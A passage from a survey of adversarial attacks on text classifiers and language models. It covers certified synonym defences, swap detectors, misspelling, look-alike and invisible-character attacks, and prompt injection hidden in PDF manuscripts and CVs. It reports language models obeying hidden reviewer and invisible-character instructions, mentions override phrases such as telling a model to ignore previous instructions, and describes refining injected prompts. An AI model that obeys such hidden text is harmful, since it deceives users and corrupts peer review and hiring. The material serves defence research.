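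An attacker who swaps "good" for "fine" changes the set from which SAFER draws. Suppose each word has a set of 100 and the two sets have 95 words in common. Then 95% of the draws for "fine" could equally well have been draws for "good". Let q be the smallest such overlap between a word and any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change all L words of a text, the share of random copies that could have come from either version is at least q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L. No label's share of the vote can therefore change by more than

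Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

At worst, the leading label loses Q and the runner-up gains Q. The result cannot change if

leading share − runner-up's share > 2Q

Suppose four words in a text each have an overlap of 0.95 and the rest have no synonyms, so their overlap is 1. Q is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19, and the leading label needs a margin of more than 37 percentage points. A vote of 70% to 30% meets the condition, but 65% to 35% doesn't. With 14 such words, 2Q is greater than 1, so even a unanimous vote doesn't meet the condition.

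Long reviews have many more replaceable words than that, yet SAFER certifies most of these reviews because it draws replacements for each word in a small group of linked synonyms from the whole group. The replacement sets for these words have an overlap of 1, so swapping one word for another has no effect on the vote. SAFER limits each set to the 100 nearest words, so in these small groups it gets the benefit of merging synonyms without the enormous group that Jia and colleagues found.

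The limit on set size strongly affects accuracy. On long film reviews, a convolutional network with sets of at most 20 words had 88.47% clean accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy. Raising the limit to 100 words left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 88.09% and raised certified accuracy to 81.16%. With 1,000 words, the draws were so varied that clean accuracy fell to 67.54% and certified accuracy to 65.13%.

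SAFER also works with BERT, reaching 87.35% certified accuracy on the same reviews. Ye and colleagues found that TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Certified accuracy was much lower on Amazon reviews, at 24.92% for SAFER and 14.00% for the better of two interval-bound methods. As with images, each certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

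*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a less favourable result for SAFER, whose clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness. The paper attributes this to chains that connect words with unrelated meanings.

### Insertions, deletions and reordering

An attacker who can add, remove or move words doesn't need synonyms. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that shuffling a few consecutive words reduced BERT's accuracy by an average of 15.4 percentage points across five datasets. SAFER's proof compares texts word by word, so it doesn't cover such changes.

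Text-CRS describes every operation as some combination of moving positions and changing vectors. The classifier pads short texts with blank tokens to a fixed length. An insertion can then move a blank into the text and give it the new word's vector, while a deletion empties a word's vector. Text-CRS uses a different kind of noise for each operation:

- For synonyms, it replaces words at random but favours close synonyms over distant ones.
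- For reordering, it shuffles word positions.
- For insertions, it adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors, because an inserted word could be almost anything.
- For deletions, it randomly removes words.

The classifier votes as before, and each type of noise has its own formula for the largest change the vote can withstand. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across three datasets and two kinds of model, including BERT. This average doesn't show how many words the attacker may change in a typical text, which matters as much as the percentage.

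Proofs of robustness to deletions can also guarantee mistakes. Removing "not" from "this is not a good film" reverses its meaning. If a certificate covers the deletion of any one word, the classifier has to give both sentences the same label, so it must mislabel one of them.

### Limiting slope and curvature

S-GBT, published in June 2026, takes a different approach. During training it calculates the steepest possible slope of the model's output with respect to each input value, and the greatest possible curvature for each pair of input values. Adding both to the loss favours models whose output changes slowly and smoothly. If the attacker changes input value j by δⱼ, the output changes by at most

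Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where M holds the limits on slope and T the limits on curvature. The first sum alone is already a valid limit, because M covers the slope everywhere in the input region. If a slope never exceeds 3, a move of 2 can't change the output by more than 6, whatever the curvature. Adding the second sum therefore can't make the guarantee tighter. Any benefit from limiting curvature has to come from its effect on training.

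Bouri and colleagues call their results "certified robust accuracy", but the figures only measure accuracy under three standard attacks. They didn't design an attack specifically against S-GBT. They also say that they count only texts the model classified correctly before the attack, which favours a model with low clean accuracy. The table compares S-GBT with its predecessor GBM, which limits only the slope, under PWWS, a synonym-swapping attack. The last column multiplies the first two figures to estimate accuracy on all texts:

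| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, GBM / S-GBT | Reported accuracy under attack | Estimated accuracy on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, film reviews | 90.2% / 79.4% | 76.3% / 80.3% | 68.8% / 63.8% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 89.6% / 88.4% | 76.8% / 86.1% | 68.8% / 76.1% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo questions | 72.8% / 63.3% | 66.2% / 88.6% | 48.2% / 56.1% |
| LSTM, Yahoo questions | 73.0% / 66.4% | 67.0% / 88.0% | 48.9% / 58.4% |

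By this calculation, S-GBT still improves on GBM in three of the four cases, but by 7 to 10 percentage points rather than the reported 9 to 22. It does worse than GBM in the fourth case, the convolutional network on film reviews.

Even this may be too generous to S-GBT, because the older defences' figures may be percentages of all texts, not just those classified correctly. Jia and colleagues' network had 81% clean accuracy and 74.2% certified accuracy, so it should withstand attack on about 92% of the reviews it classifies correctly. Bouri and colleagues report only 76.0% under a genetic attack for a similar network trained with interval bounds. Differences in the permitted synonyms could explain some of the gap, but 76.0% looks more like a percentage of all reviews. If GBM's figures also count all texts, S-GBT does worse than GBM in all four cases, though only slightly with the LSTM on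 film reviews.

### Words that are not on the list

The main limit of a synonym proof is that it covers only the substitutions on its list. Jia and colleagues cover the eight nearest neighbours of each word, and SAFER covers words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The TextFooler attack considers up to 50 candidates with a similarity as low as 0.7. Ye and colleagues write that BERT's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least the certified 87.35%, which follows only if TextFooler takes its substitutions from SAFER's list. Bouri and colleagues criticise many certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

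Paraphrases are a more serious problem because they can change the number of words, their order and the sentence structure at once. The language-model attack that Sultana and colleagues tested on GPT-4o rewrites whole sentences. For unlisted words, Ye and colleagues suggest adding a general "unknown word" token to every word's synonyms, but they leave this to future work.

A longer list of synonyms isn't necessarily better, because it may include words with different meanings, and the classifier then has to ignore differences that should affect its answer. A fixed list also can't account for context, although Jia and colleagues partly address this by using a language model to remove replacements that don't fit the sentence.

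A short synonym list may be less of a weakness against single-word swaps than it seems. TextFooler rarely succeeded when Morris and colleagues applied stricter filters, which suggests that many words outside a strict list are poor synonyms. However, an attacker may not care if the text reads badly.

### Detecting swapped words

A detector looks for the effects of a swap, so it doesn't need a list of the attacker's synonyms. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that removes each word in turn and records how far the predicted label's score remains above the next highest. In one of the paper's examples, an attack changes "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke" in a review, and the label changes from negative to positive. Removing "tough" turns the positive label's lead of 4.02 into a deficit of 3.64. In the original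 review, removing "worst" only reduces the negative label's lead from 6.89 to 3.43. Attacks change as few words as possible, so an attacked text's label often depends on one or two replacements.

A small classifier, trained on 1,500 original and 1,500 altered reviews, learns to recognise this pattern. It detected 95.2% of altered film reviews and wrongly flagged 10.5% of the originals. A more cautious threshold raised detection to 98.4% and false alarms to 17.7%. The detector also worked on attacks it hadn't been trained on, catching 97.3% of the reviews altered by TextFooler. It was less reliable on short reviews, in which a single word often decides the label even without an attack. It also needs to query the classifier it protects once for every word.

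*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) detects synonym swaps with only two queries to the classifier. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to tell which words in a sentence another model has replaced. RTD-Guard hides the five tokens (words or parts of words) that ELECTRA rates most likely to have been replaced, then measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes. It raises an alarm if the square of the change is above 0.09, or a change of more than about 0.3.

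In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and a news classifier's label switched from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. With the suspicious tokens hidden, the classifier's confidence in science and technology was 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for world news. Confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, and the square of that drop is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

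Zhu and colleagues compared seven detectors on three datasets and four attacks, with each detector set to flag 10% of unaltered texts. RTD-Guard detected 96.3% to 100% of the altered texts, and the word-removal method detected 91.4% to 100%. A filter that uses GPT-2, an older language model, to find improbable wording detected 13.9% to 69.5%. On 2,444 news items, RTD-Guard took 35 seconds and the word-removal method took 384 seconds.

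A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If one text in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 texts contain 100 attacks. A detector that catches 98 of them also flags 9,990 ordinary texts, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. Such a detector could still be useful if an alarm only triggers a slower check.

These experiments didn't test either detector against an adaptive attack. Mosca and colleagues leave such tests to future work and warn that their method could encourage attacks that don't depend on a few words. RTD-Guard is similarly vulnerable because it hides only five tokens, so an attacker could try to spread the effect over more tokens. ELECTRA is also public, so the attacker could discard any replacement it flags. These extra conditions would leave fewer usable swaps, but the published detection rates don't show how many attacks would still succeed.

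### Defences and large language models

None of these experiments tested a defence on a large language model. The largest classifier they used was BERT, and interval bounds already fail at that size. SAFER could in principle protect a much larger model because it needs only the model's outputs, but it would take a lot of computation. If it drew 1,000 copies of each text, every classification would require 1,000 queries.

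The two detectors need far fewer queries but depend on the classifier's scores, which services built on large language models often don't return. They also look for individual words that have an unusual effect or don't fit their context, and a fluent rewrite of the whole text may contain no such words. Zhu and colleagues suggest that RTD-Guard might in future be used against hidden instructions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a language model break its rules), but they report no tests on either.

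## Misspelt, look-alike and invisible characters

An attacker can preserve meaning more easily by misspelling a word than by swapping in a synonym, because most people still read "beuatiful" as "beautiful". A classifier may treat the two spellings differently, since the text first goes through a tokeniser, which splits it into words or parts of words and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary.

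Older classifiers that work with whole words don't have "beuatiful" in their vocabulary, so the tokeniser replaces it with a general "unknown" symbol and the word's meaning is lost. BERT's tokeniser instead splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces, taking the longest piece that fits each time. If those pieces are "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", swapping two letters replaces the single familiar token for "beautiful" with four tokens that BERT learned mostly from other words.

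*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that exploits this weakness. Like TextFooler, it first ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score. It then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in the most important ones, changing "computer" to "comptuer", for example. The result is rarely another real word, because seven letters can form about eight billion combinations and a typical vocabulary has at most 50,000 entries.

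On emails averaging 190 words, 30 such edits cut an LSTM spam filter's accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%. When the words to edit were chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 67.8%. Gao and colleagues also allowed 30 edits on news items averaging 41 words, which is enough to misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an item, so those results are weaker evidence about subtle attacks.

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduces VIPER, an attack that replaces randomly chosen letters with similar-looking ones, such as accented versions. Six people who tried to restore the original sentences recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, even when VIPER had altered 80% of them. With 40% altered, three programs that label parts of speech scored below 60% of their normal accuracy.

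People found simple accents much easier to read than the stranger replacements, but both harmed the models about equally. The models had learned almost nothing about the shapes of characters, so to them "ê" was no closer to "e" than an unrelated symbol.

### Restoring words before classifying them

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) measured how much a single edit can lower a classifier's accuracy. The attacker could swap, drop or add a letter inside a word, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard, but could not change the word's first or last letter. When the attacker tried every permitted edit until the label changed, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. In a check with human readers, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

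BERT splits words into pieces, which made it more vulnerable than a classifier that used whole words. The whole-word classifier's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. In "beautiful", an attacker can swap any of six pairs of inner letters, drop any of seven letters, or insert a letter in up to 208 ways. A whole-word classifier receives the same "unknown" symbol for nearly all of these misspellings, whereas BERT receives many different sequences of pieces, and the attacker needs only one that produces the wrong label. Insertions offer the most choice, and they cut BERT's accuracy to 46.2%, compared with 64.1% for swaps.

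Pruthi and colleagues' defence is a separate network that restores each word before the classifier receives it. The network represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. For other edits, the network uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word.

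When the network doesn't recognise a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, consult a second network with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a". The table compares these options with other defences for BERT:

| Defence | Unaltered reviews | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Random misspellings added to training | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
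| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recognition, second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training barely helped because the model didn't generalise to misspellings of new words. Mosca and colleagues describe spell checkers as successful against character edits, but the spell checker tested here still left a third of the reviews misclassified after one edit.

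The second network restored words more accurately than the neutral-word option, with an error rate of 6.9% compared with 10.6%, but it gave less protection. Substituting the same neutral word every time leaves the attacker fewer different inputs to try. However, the neutral-word option also changed correctly spelled names, which lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% in a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

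The 75.0% accuracy after one edit is stronger evidence than most figures for accuracy under attack, because the attacker tried every permitted edit. The search for two edits was greedy, so 68.0% is only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst pair of edits. Neither figure covers letters from other alphabets, because the network's input can represent only 66 different characters.

### Changes that don't show on the screen

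Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, went further and left the displayed text looking the same. Computers store text as a sequence of numbered characters, usually following the Unicode standard, and separate software draws those characters on the screen. The model receives the stored sequence, while a person sees only the drawing. Four kinds of change exploit this difference:

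- **Invisible characters** have a number but no shape or width. One placed inside a word can make the tokeniser split it.
- **Look-alike letters**, or homoglyphs, have different numbers but the same or nearly the same shape, like the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a".
- **Reordering controls** tell the software to draw characters in a different order from the stored one. They exist because some scripts run from right to left. An attacker can store letters in a scrambled order and have them appear in the right one.
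- **Deletion controls**, such as backspace, make some software erase a neighbouring character. If the attacker adds a letter followed by a backspace, the reader sees neither, but the model receives both.

These changes are the closest text has to an unseen image perturbation. An image classifier receives the same pixels that the screen shows, so the attacker has to keep the changes small. In text, one invisible character can turn a familiar word into several unrelated tokens, which greatly changes the model's input but leaves the displayed string the same. The budget is the number of insertions or replacements. Boucher and colleagues allowed up to five in most experiments, but a reader wouldn't notice fifty invisible characters either.

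The attack searches for good positions with differential evolution, a method that needs no gradients. It starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of numbers that determine where the changes go. To make a new candidate, it adds a scaled difference between two candidates to a third. For example, if three candidates place a character at positions 12, 20 and 8, and the scale is 0.5, the new position is 12 + 0.5 × (20 − 8) = 18. The new candidate replaces the old one if it changes the model's output more. Ten rounds need roughly 350 queries.

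Boucher and colleagues attacked five open models and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective, which rates comments for toxicity. Besides translation and toxicity, the attacks covered entailment, sentiment and finding names in text. One change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three made most of them practically useless.

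In one of their examples, an open model translates "And I think about my father" into French. When the sentence is unaltered, the translation matches the reference exactly and scores 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. One invisible character splits "about" into "a" and "bout". "Bout" is a French word for "end", and the model produces a sentence containing it about the end of a race. That translation scores 19.3. With two invisible characters, "father" splits into "fat" and "her", and the translation mentions body fat. With three, the output is an unrelated sentence about people's souls and scores 1.9.

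The attacker can also choose which wrong answer the model gives. With up to five changes, Boucher and colleagues made an entailment model give the label they chose in up to 80.0% of cases, although about a third would have had that label without any attack. The rate was still 79.6% when the attacker could see only the label and not the confidence scores that TextFooler needs. Changes made against one commercial translation service also worked on the other.

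Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open models, probably because their tokenisers discard them. With a budget of ten changes, the hidden changes were about as effective against an entailment model as earlier attacks that visibly alter the text. The main advantage of the hidden changes is therefore that people don't notice them.

Whether a character is invisible depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that were invisible in all three. Most programs don't copy text hidden by deletion controls to the clipboard, so an attacker who uses these controls usually has to send the stored characters directly to the model.

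Spammers and phishers used some of these tricks before researchers studied them as adversarial attacks. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a company could hide bad news in its financial filings in the same way, so that analysts' search engines would miss words visible on the page. In tests on automated fact-checking, *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) found that the attack often altered the names and main verbs a claim depended on, which also made the evidence harder to retrieve.

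### Cleaning the text, and what it costs

Many hidden characters are easier to defend against than synonym swaps, because software can convert the altered and original strings into the same sequence. The classifier then gives the same answer for both, whatever its weaknesses. However, it is difficult to do this without damaging ordinary text.

**Unicode normalisation** converts equivalent characters to a standard form. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort collections of text, describes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and includes "²" and "2", so applying it turns "5²" into "52". Normalisation alone stops few of these attacks, because neither kind merges the Latin and Cyrillic "a", which Unicode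 treats as different letters, or removes a zero-width space.

Eger and colleagues tested **mapping look-alikes to a common letter**, replacing every non-standard character with the most similar plain English one. This restored performance almost completely when the VIPER attack had only added accents, but it slightly lowered performance on unaltered text because it corrupted foreign words. In German, for instance, "schön" (beautiful) would become "schon" (already). For the harder replacements, training on altered text and giving the model information about character shapes usually worked better.

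A more careful rule would change only words that mix alphabets, such as an English word with one Cyrillic letter. That would leave normal Russian unchanged, but it would miss a word written entirely in look-alikes. The Russian word "сор" (litter) looks just like the English word "cop", and only the context shows which the writer meant. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of confusable characters, but Boucher and colleagues consider mapping them all a daunting task.

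Stripping invisible characters does little harm to English text, but two of the three that Boucher and colleagues used in their attack, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, have ordinary uses elsewhere. Many Persian words contain a non-joiner, for example between a verb and its prefix. In several Indian scripts, joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring consonants merge into a combined shape. A joiner also combines the emoji for a woman and a laptop into a single emoji of a woman at a computer.

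A filter could keep these characters only where the neighbouring letters or emoji require them. This would protect English text but still allow some attacks in Persian, where a non-joiner makes no visible difference after a letter that never connects to the next one.

**Reordering controls** need similar care, because text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with English sometimes needs them to display correctly. Boucher and colleagues suggest rearranging the stored characters to match the displayed order. The software must also restore the reading order, because storing Hebrew from left to right as displayed would give the model every word backwards. Deletion controls have few legitimate uses in a model's input, so a service can carry out the deletions or reject the text.

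**Optical character recognition (OCR)** avoids the need for separate rules for each kind of change. The defender renders the string as an image, uses software to read the letters back, and passes the result to the model. Boucher and colleagues tried this on their examples against the open translation model. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. However, reading errors reduced the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%.

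Those examples weren't designed to defeat OCR. An adaptive attacker could search for look-alikes that the OCR software misreads, and it already misread look-alikes more often than ordinary letters. The attacker would still have much less freedom than in an image attack, because they can choose characters but not individual pixels. Mixed-language text is a harder problem, since the software must recognise every script and would still have to guess between Cyrillic "сор" and Latin "cop".

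### Current language models

Many current language models use tokenisers that can represent any character by the bytes that encode it. An unusual letter becomes a rare sequence instead of an "unknown" symbol, so the model may still identify the intended word.

Smaller classifiers remain easy to fool. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes cut the detection rate from 100% to 87%, and replacing 20%, about 60 per text, cut it to 59%. The replacements were random, so a search for the best positions might do more damage with fewer changes.

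*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that the most popular large models often recognise a familiar look-alike character and restore the original. They miss some rarer look-alikes, including a version of the digit 7 that people can read easily but Gemini couldn't identify. An attacker can find such characters by asking the model about them. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) found that open models differed widely in resistance and that size alone didn't explain the differences.

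Models that are better at reading invisible characters may also follow instructions hidden in them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on instructions written entirely in invisible characters. The models sometimes decoded and followed them, and did so much more often when they could use tools. The older translation model failed because invisible characters broke up the words in its input, whereas these models can recover a message the user never sees. Removing unneeded invisible characters before the text reaches the model helps against both problems.

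Developers can test their models with garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses and now includes all four kinds of change from *Bad Characters*.

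## PDF documents with text that only the machine reads

A PDF file can hide whole sentences from human readers while leaving them readable to a language model. When someone uploads a PDF to a service built on a language model, software usually extracts the text and passes it to the model. The person sees the rendered page but rarely the extracted text, so they are unlikely to notice if the document's author has made the two differ.

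Some authors hide instructions, hoping the model will obey them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Other authors hide only extra content, such as a list of skills in a CV.

### Manuscripts, reviewers and CVs

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) describes a search for typical phrases that found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had found. The instructions were in white or microscopic type. Ten manuscripts contained a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to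 praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

The real number is probably higher, because an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Seven manuscripts used identical wording, which suggests authors copied it from each other or from a common source.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't favour the author. But Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found at least one preprint that does fit the trap explanation, with a hidden instruction asking any AI reviewer to include the phrase "methodically considered".

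The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set the same kind of trap for its reviewers in 2026. Some of them had agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

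*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had promised not to use a language model. The conference deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person designated to review in return for the paper's submission had broken the promise. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method had wrongly flagged even one.

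In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and reviewers could avoid it by rewriting the model's answer, so it probably caught only the most careless reviewers.

Hidden text in CVs is an older practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained only extra content and no instructions. The extra content was most often a list of skills, and some applicants had copied the requirements from the job advertisement. The rest contained instructions such as "Hire Me", often combined with a command to disregard earlier instructions.

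In the set of CVs that goes back furthest, between 0.6% and 0.8% had hidden text from 2019 to 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. That is within its earlier range, although the study's abstract stresses a recent increase. The number of such CVs may still be growing, because the number of applications is growing. Applicants were already using hidden text to list skills in 2019, presumably to match keyword searches, before employers commonly screened CVs with language models.

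The 1% figure is uncertain. In a manual check, about one flagged CV in seven was a false alarm, which would reduce the share to about 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues still call 1% a lower bound, because the detector may have missed some cases. They checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But with a sample of 100, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. That would be more than 1,800 missed CVs, over twice as many as either detector flagged in that group.

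The study didn't measure whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. Researchers have tested the instructions in the manuscripts, with conflicting results.

### Whether the hidden instructions worked

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to review two papers rejected by a machine-learning conference, five times each. The average scores were 8.3 and 8 out of 10. They then added a hidden instruction, taken from a real manuscript, to give a positive review with no negatives. The averages became 8.7 and 8, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. A larger test on the same two papers, with five real instructions and four ways of asking for a review, also found no measurable effect.

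A paper that already scores 8 has little room to rise, but this can't be the whole explanation, because three other hidden instructions raised GPT-4o's scores significantly in the same test. One was a very long instruction from an earlier study. The other two were Collu and colleagues' own, and imitated the markers that separate the parts of a conversation in the model's input, which makes the model more likely to treat hidden text as a request from the user.

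In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found larger effects from the real instructions. They sampled 100 papers submitted to a 2025 conference, added the instructions in tiny white type, and had each model review every paper three times. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12 out of 10.

| Hidden instruction | Manuscripts with this wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 |
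|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Give only a positive review | 7 | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 |
| Recommend acceptance | 3 | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 |
| Both, and mention no negatives | 2 | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 |
| Follow a detailed outline | 3 | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 |

The remaining three manuscripts used variants of the first instruction. The most common wording had almost no effect on Gemini or GPT-5. The wording that worked best on Gemini and DeepSeek appeared in only two of the 18 manuscripts, so most authors had chosen a fairly weak instruction for those models.

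GPT-5 responded differently. Telling it to recommend acceptance raised the average by 0.82, but the combined instruction, which begins by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, raised it by only 0.20. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learned in training to resist that well-known phrase. The detailed outline worked best on GPT-5, perhaps because it doesn't contain the phrase and looks more like a conference's reviewing guidelines.

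Several differences between the two studies could explain why their results differ. Collu and colleagues uploaded PDFs to ChatGPT and so depended on whatever software it used to read them. Zhou and colleagues chose a text extractor that preserved the hidden text, which ensured that the instruction reached the model. They also used many more papers. They didn't test GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to the model. A third test, by Keuper, supports the larger effects. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, report that he used 1,000 conference papers and found that simple white-text instructions strongly pushed language models towards very positive ratings. Even without hidden text, many of the models were already inclined to accept papers.

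The effect of hidden instructions also depends on what the reviewer asks for. When Lin asked a model for a negative review or critical comments, the hidden instructions didn't change its output. They have more scope to do so when a reviewer simply asks for "a review".

An attacker can also improve an instruction by testing it. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instruction up to three times, based on the review that the instruction had produced. The average score rose to 9.84 for Gemini and 10.00 for DeepSeek, but only to 6.99 for GPT-5. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because they use the highest score from all the rounds. Scores vary, so the highest tends to be above average even if the rewriting does nothing.

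The attacker doesn't need to know which model a reviewer will use. Instructions refined against GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's average score by 2.72 points, but those refined against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's by only 0.15, since they were mostly short, blunt commands. An attacker would therefore do better to refine instructions against a model that is harder to influence.

These experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier. The more recent ICML test shows that many models still followed hidden instructions in 2026. But ICML asked for two harmless phrases, which a model can add to a review without disobeying the reviewer, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often the same models would follow an instruction to suppress criticism.

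### Why the page and the extracted text can differ

Besides white text, fonts can also make what people see differ from what a model receives. A PDF stores a page as a list of drawing commands, and a typical command places numbered codes from a font at a certain position. A viewer draws the page by looking up the shape that the font assigns to each code, while text extraction software looks up the letter for each code, usually in a separate table. The font may draw "R" for a code that the table lists as "A".

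The separate table lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts, and it lets screen readers read that text aloud. The PDF standard doesn't require the drawn shapes and the extracted letters to match. It also allows the drawing commands to appear in any order, because each command gives its own position on the page.

Liu and Jiang (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, searched systematically for such mismatches. Working from a machine-readable version of the standard, they generated test files on which programs might disagree, ran the files through several PDF programs, and confirmed 25 mismatches of four kinds:

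- **False declarations (3).** The file declares that a visible passage stands for different text. The page shows "SAFE", for example, and the extracted text contains "FRAUD".
- **Hidden text (11).** The text is in the file, but people can't see it because it is transparent, tiny, covered by something else or outside the page.
- **Reading order (3).** The words are all visible, but the file stores them in a different order. If a table shows "Ann" beside "approved" and "Ben" beside "rejected", the extracted text might pair each name with the other's result.
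- **Font decoding (8).** The font lacks information that text extraction needs, and each program fills the gap in its own way. In one test file, the page shows "ABC" and some programs extract "CAB".

Fourteen of the 25 mismatches therefore involve no hidden text. A filter that deletes hidden text would not fix them, because the software reads the visible text as something else.

Liu and Jiang tested 16 programs for reading PDFs, and all of them had some of the mismatches. Adobe Acrobat had nine, the fewest of the ten programs that also display pages. PDFium, a widely used open-source library, had 22.

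They then tested seven commercial language-model services that accept PDFs. The test documents contained false statements or altered answers but no instructions, and the questions were ordinary requests to summarise a document or find a fact in it. One page, for example, showed the review code LARK-27, while the extracted text had LARK-27XQ9. Each service gave the false answer at least once in ten attempts for between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches between page and extracted text. Most of the mismatches that succeeded did so in at least eight of the ten attempts. In 1,260 control runs without the mismatch, no model gave the false answer.

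Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help here, because these documents contain none. A model that outputs "LARK-27XQ9" has processed its input correctly, and the error occurred before the model received the text.

This is also why the choice of model matters less than the software that extracts the text for it. Three Anthropic models of different sizes had the same 15 weaknesses. GPT-5.4 had 21 through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure, which apparently filters out some text with an abnormal size or position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15 through Anthropic's programming interface and 19 on its chat website. Models run on one's own computer are still vulnerable because they also depend on an extractor. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models locally, passed on the false text for 16 and 17 mismatches respectively.

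An attacker can partly work out which software a service uses, because programs misread the same file in different ways. In a controlled test, 16 programs each produced a different result from the same four-page file. An auditor could use such a file to check a supplier's service, although extra processing in a commercial product can make the results less clear.

### Defences and their costs

A defender has access to both the drawn page and the stored text of a PDF, and the defences differ in how much of this information they use. The table gives their main results. The false-alarm rates for the two CV detectors are estimates from the manual check. The times come from different computers and documents, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

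| Defence | What it covers | False alarms | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for hidden text | 3 of 11 kinds of hidden text | Not reported | Not reported |
| Static scanner (Liu and Jiang) | All 25 mismatches in its own test files | Up to 6.8% of academic papers for one kind | Under 0.3 seconds |
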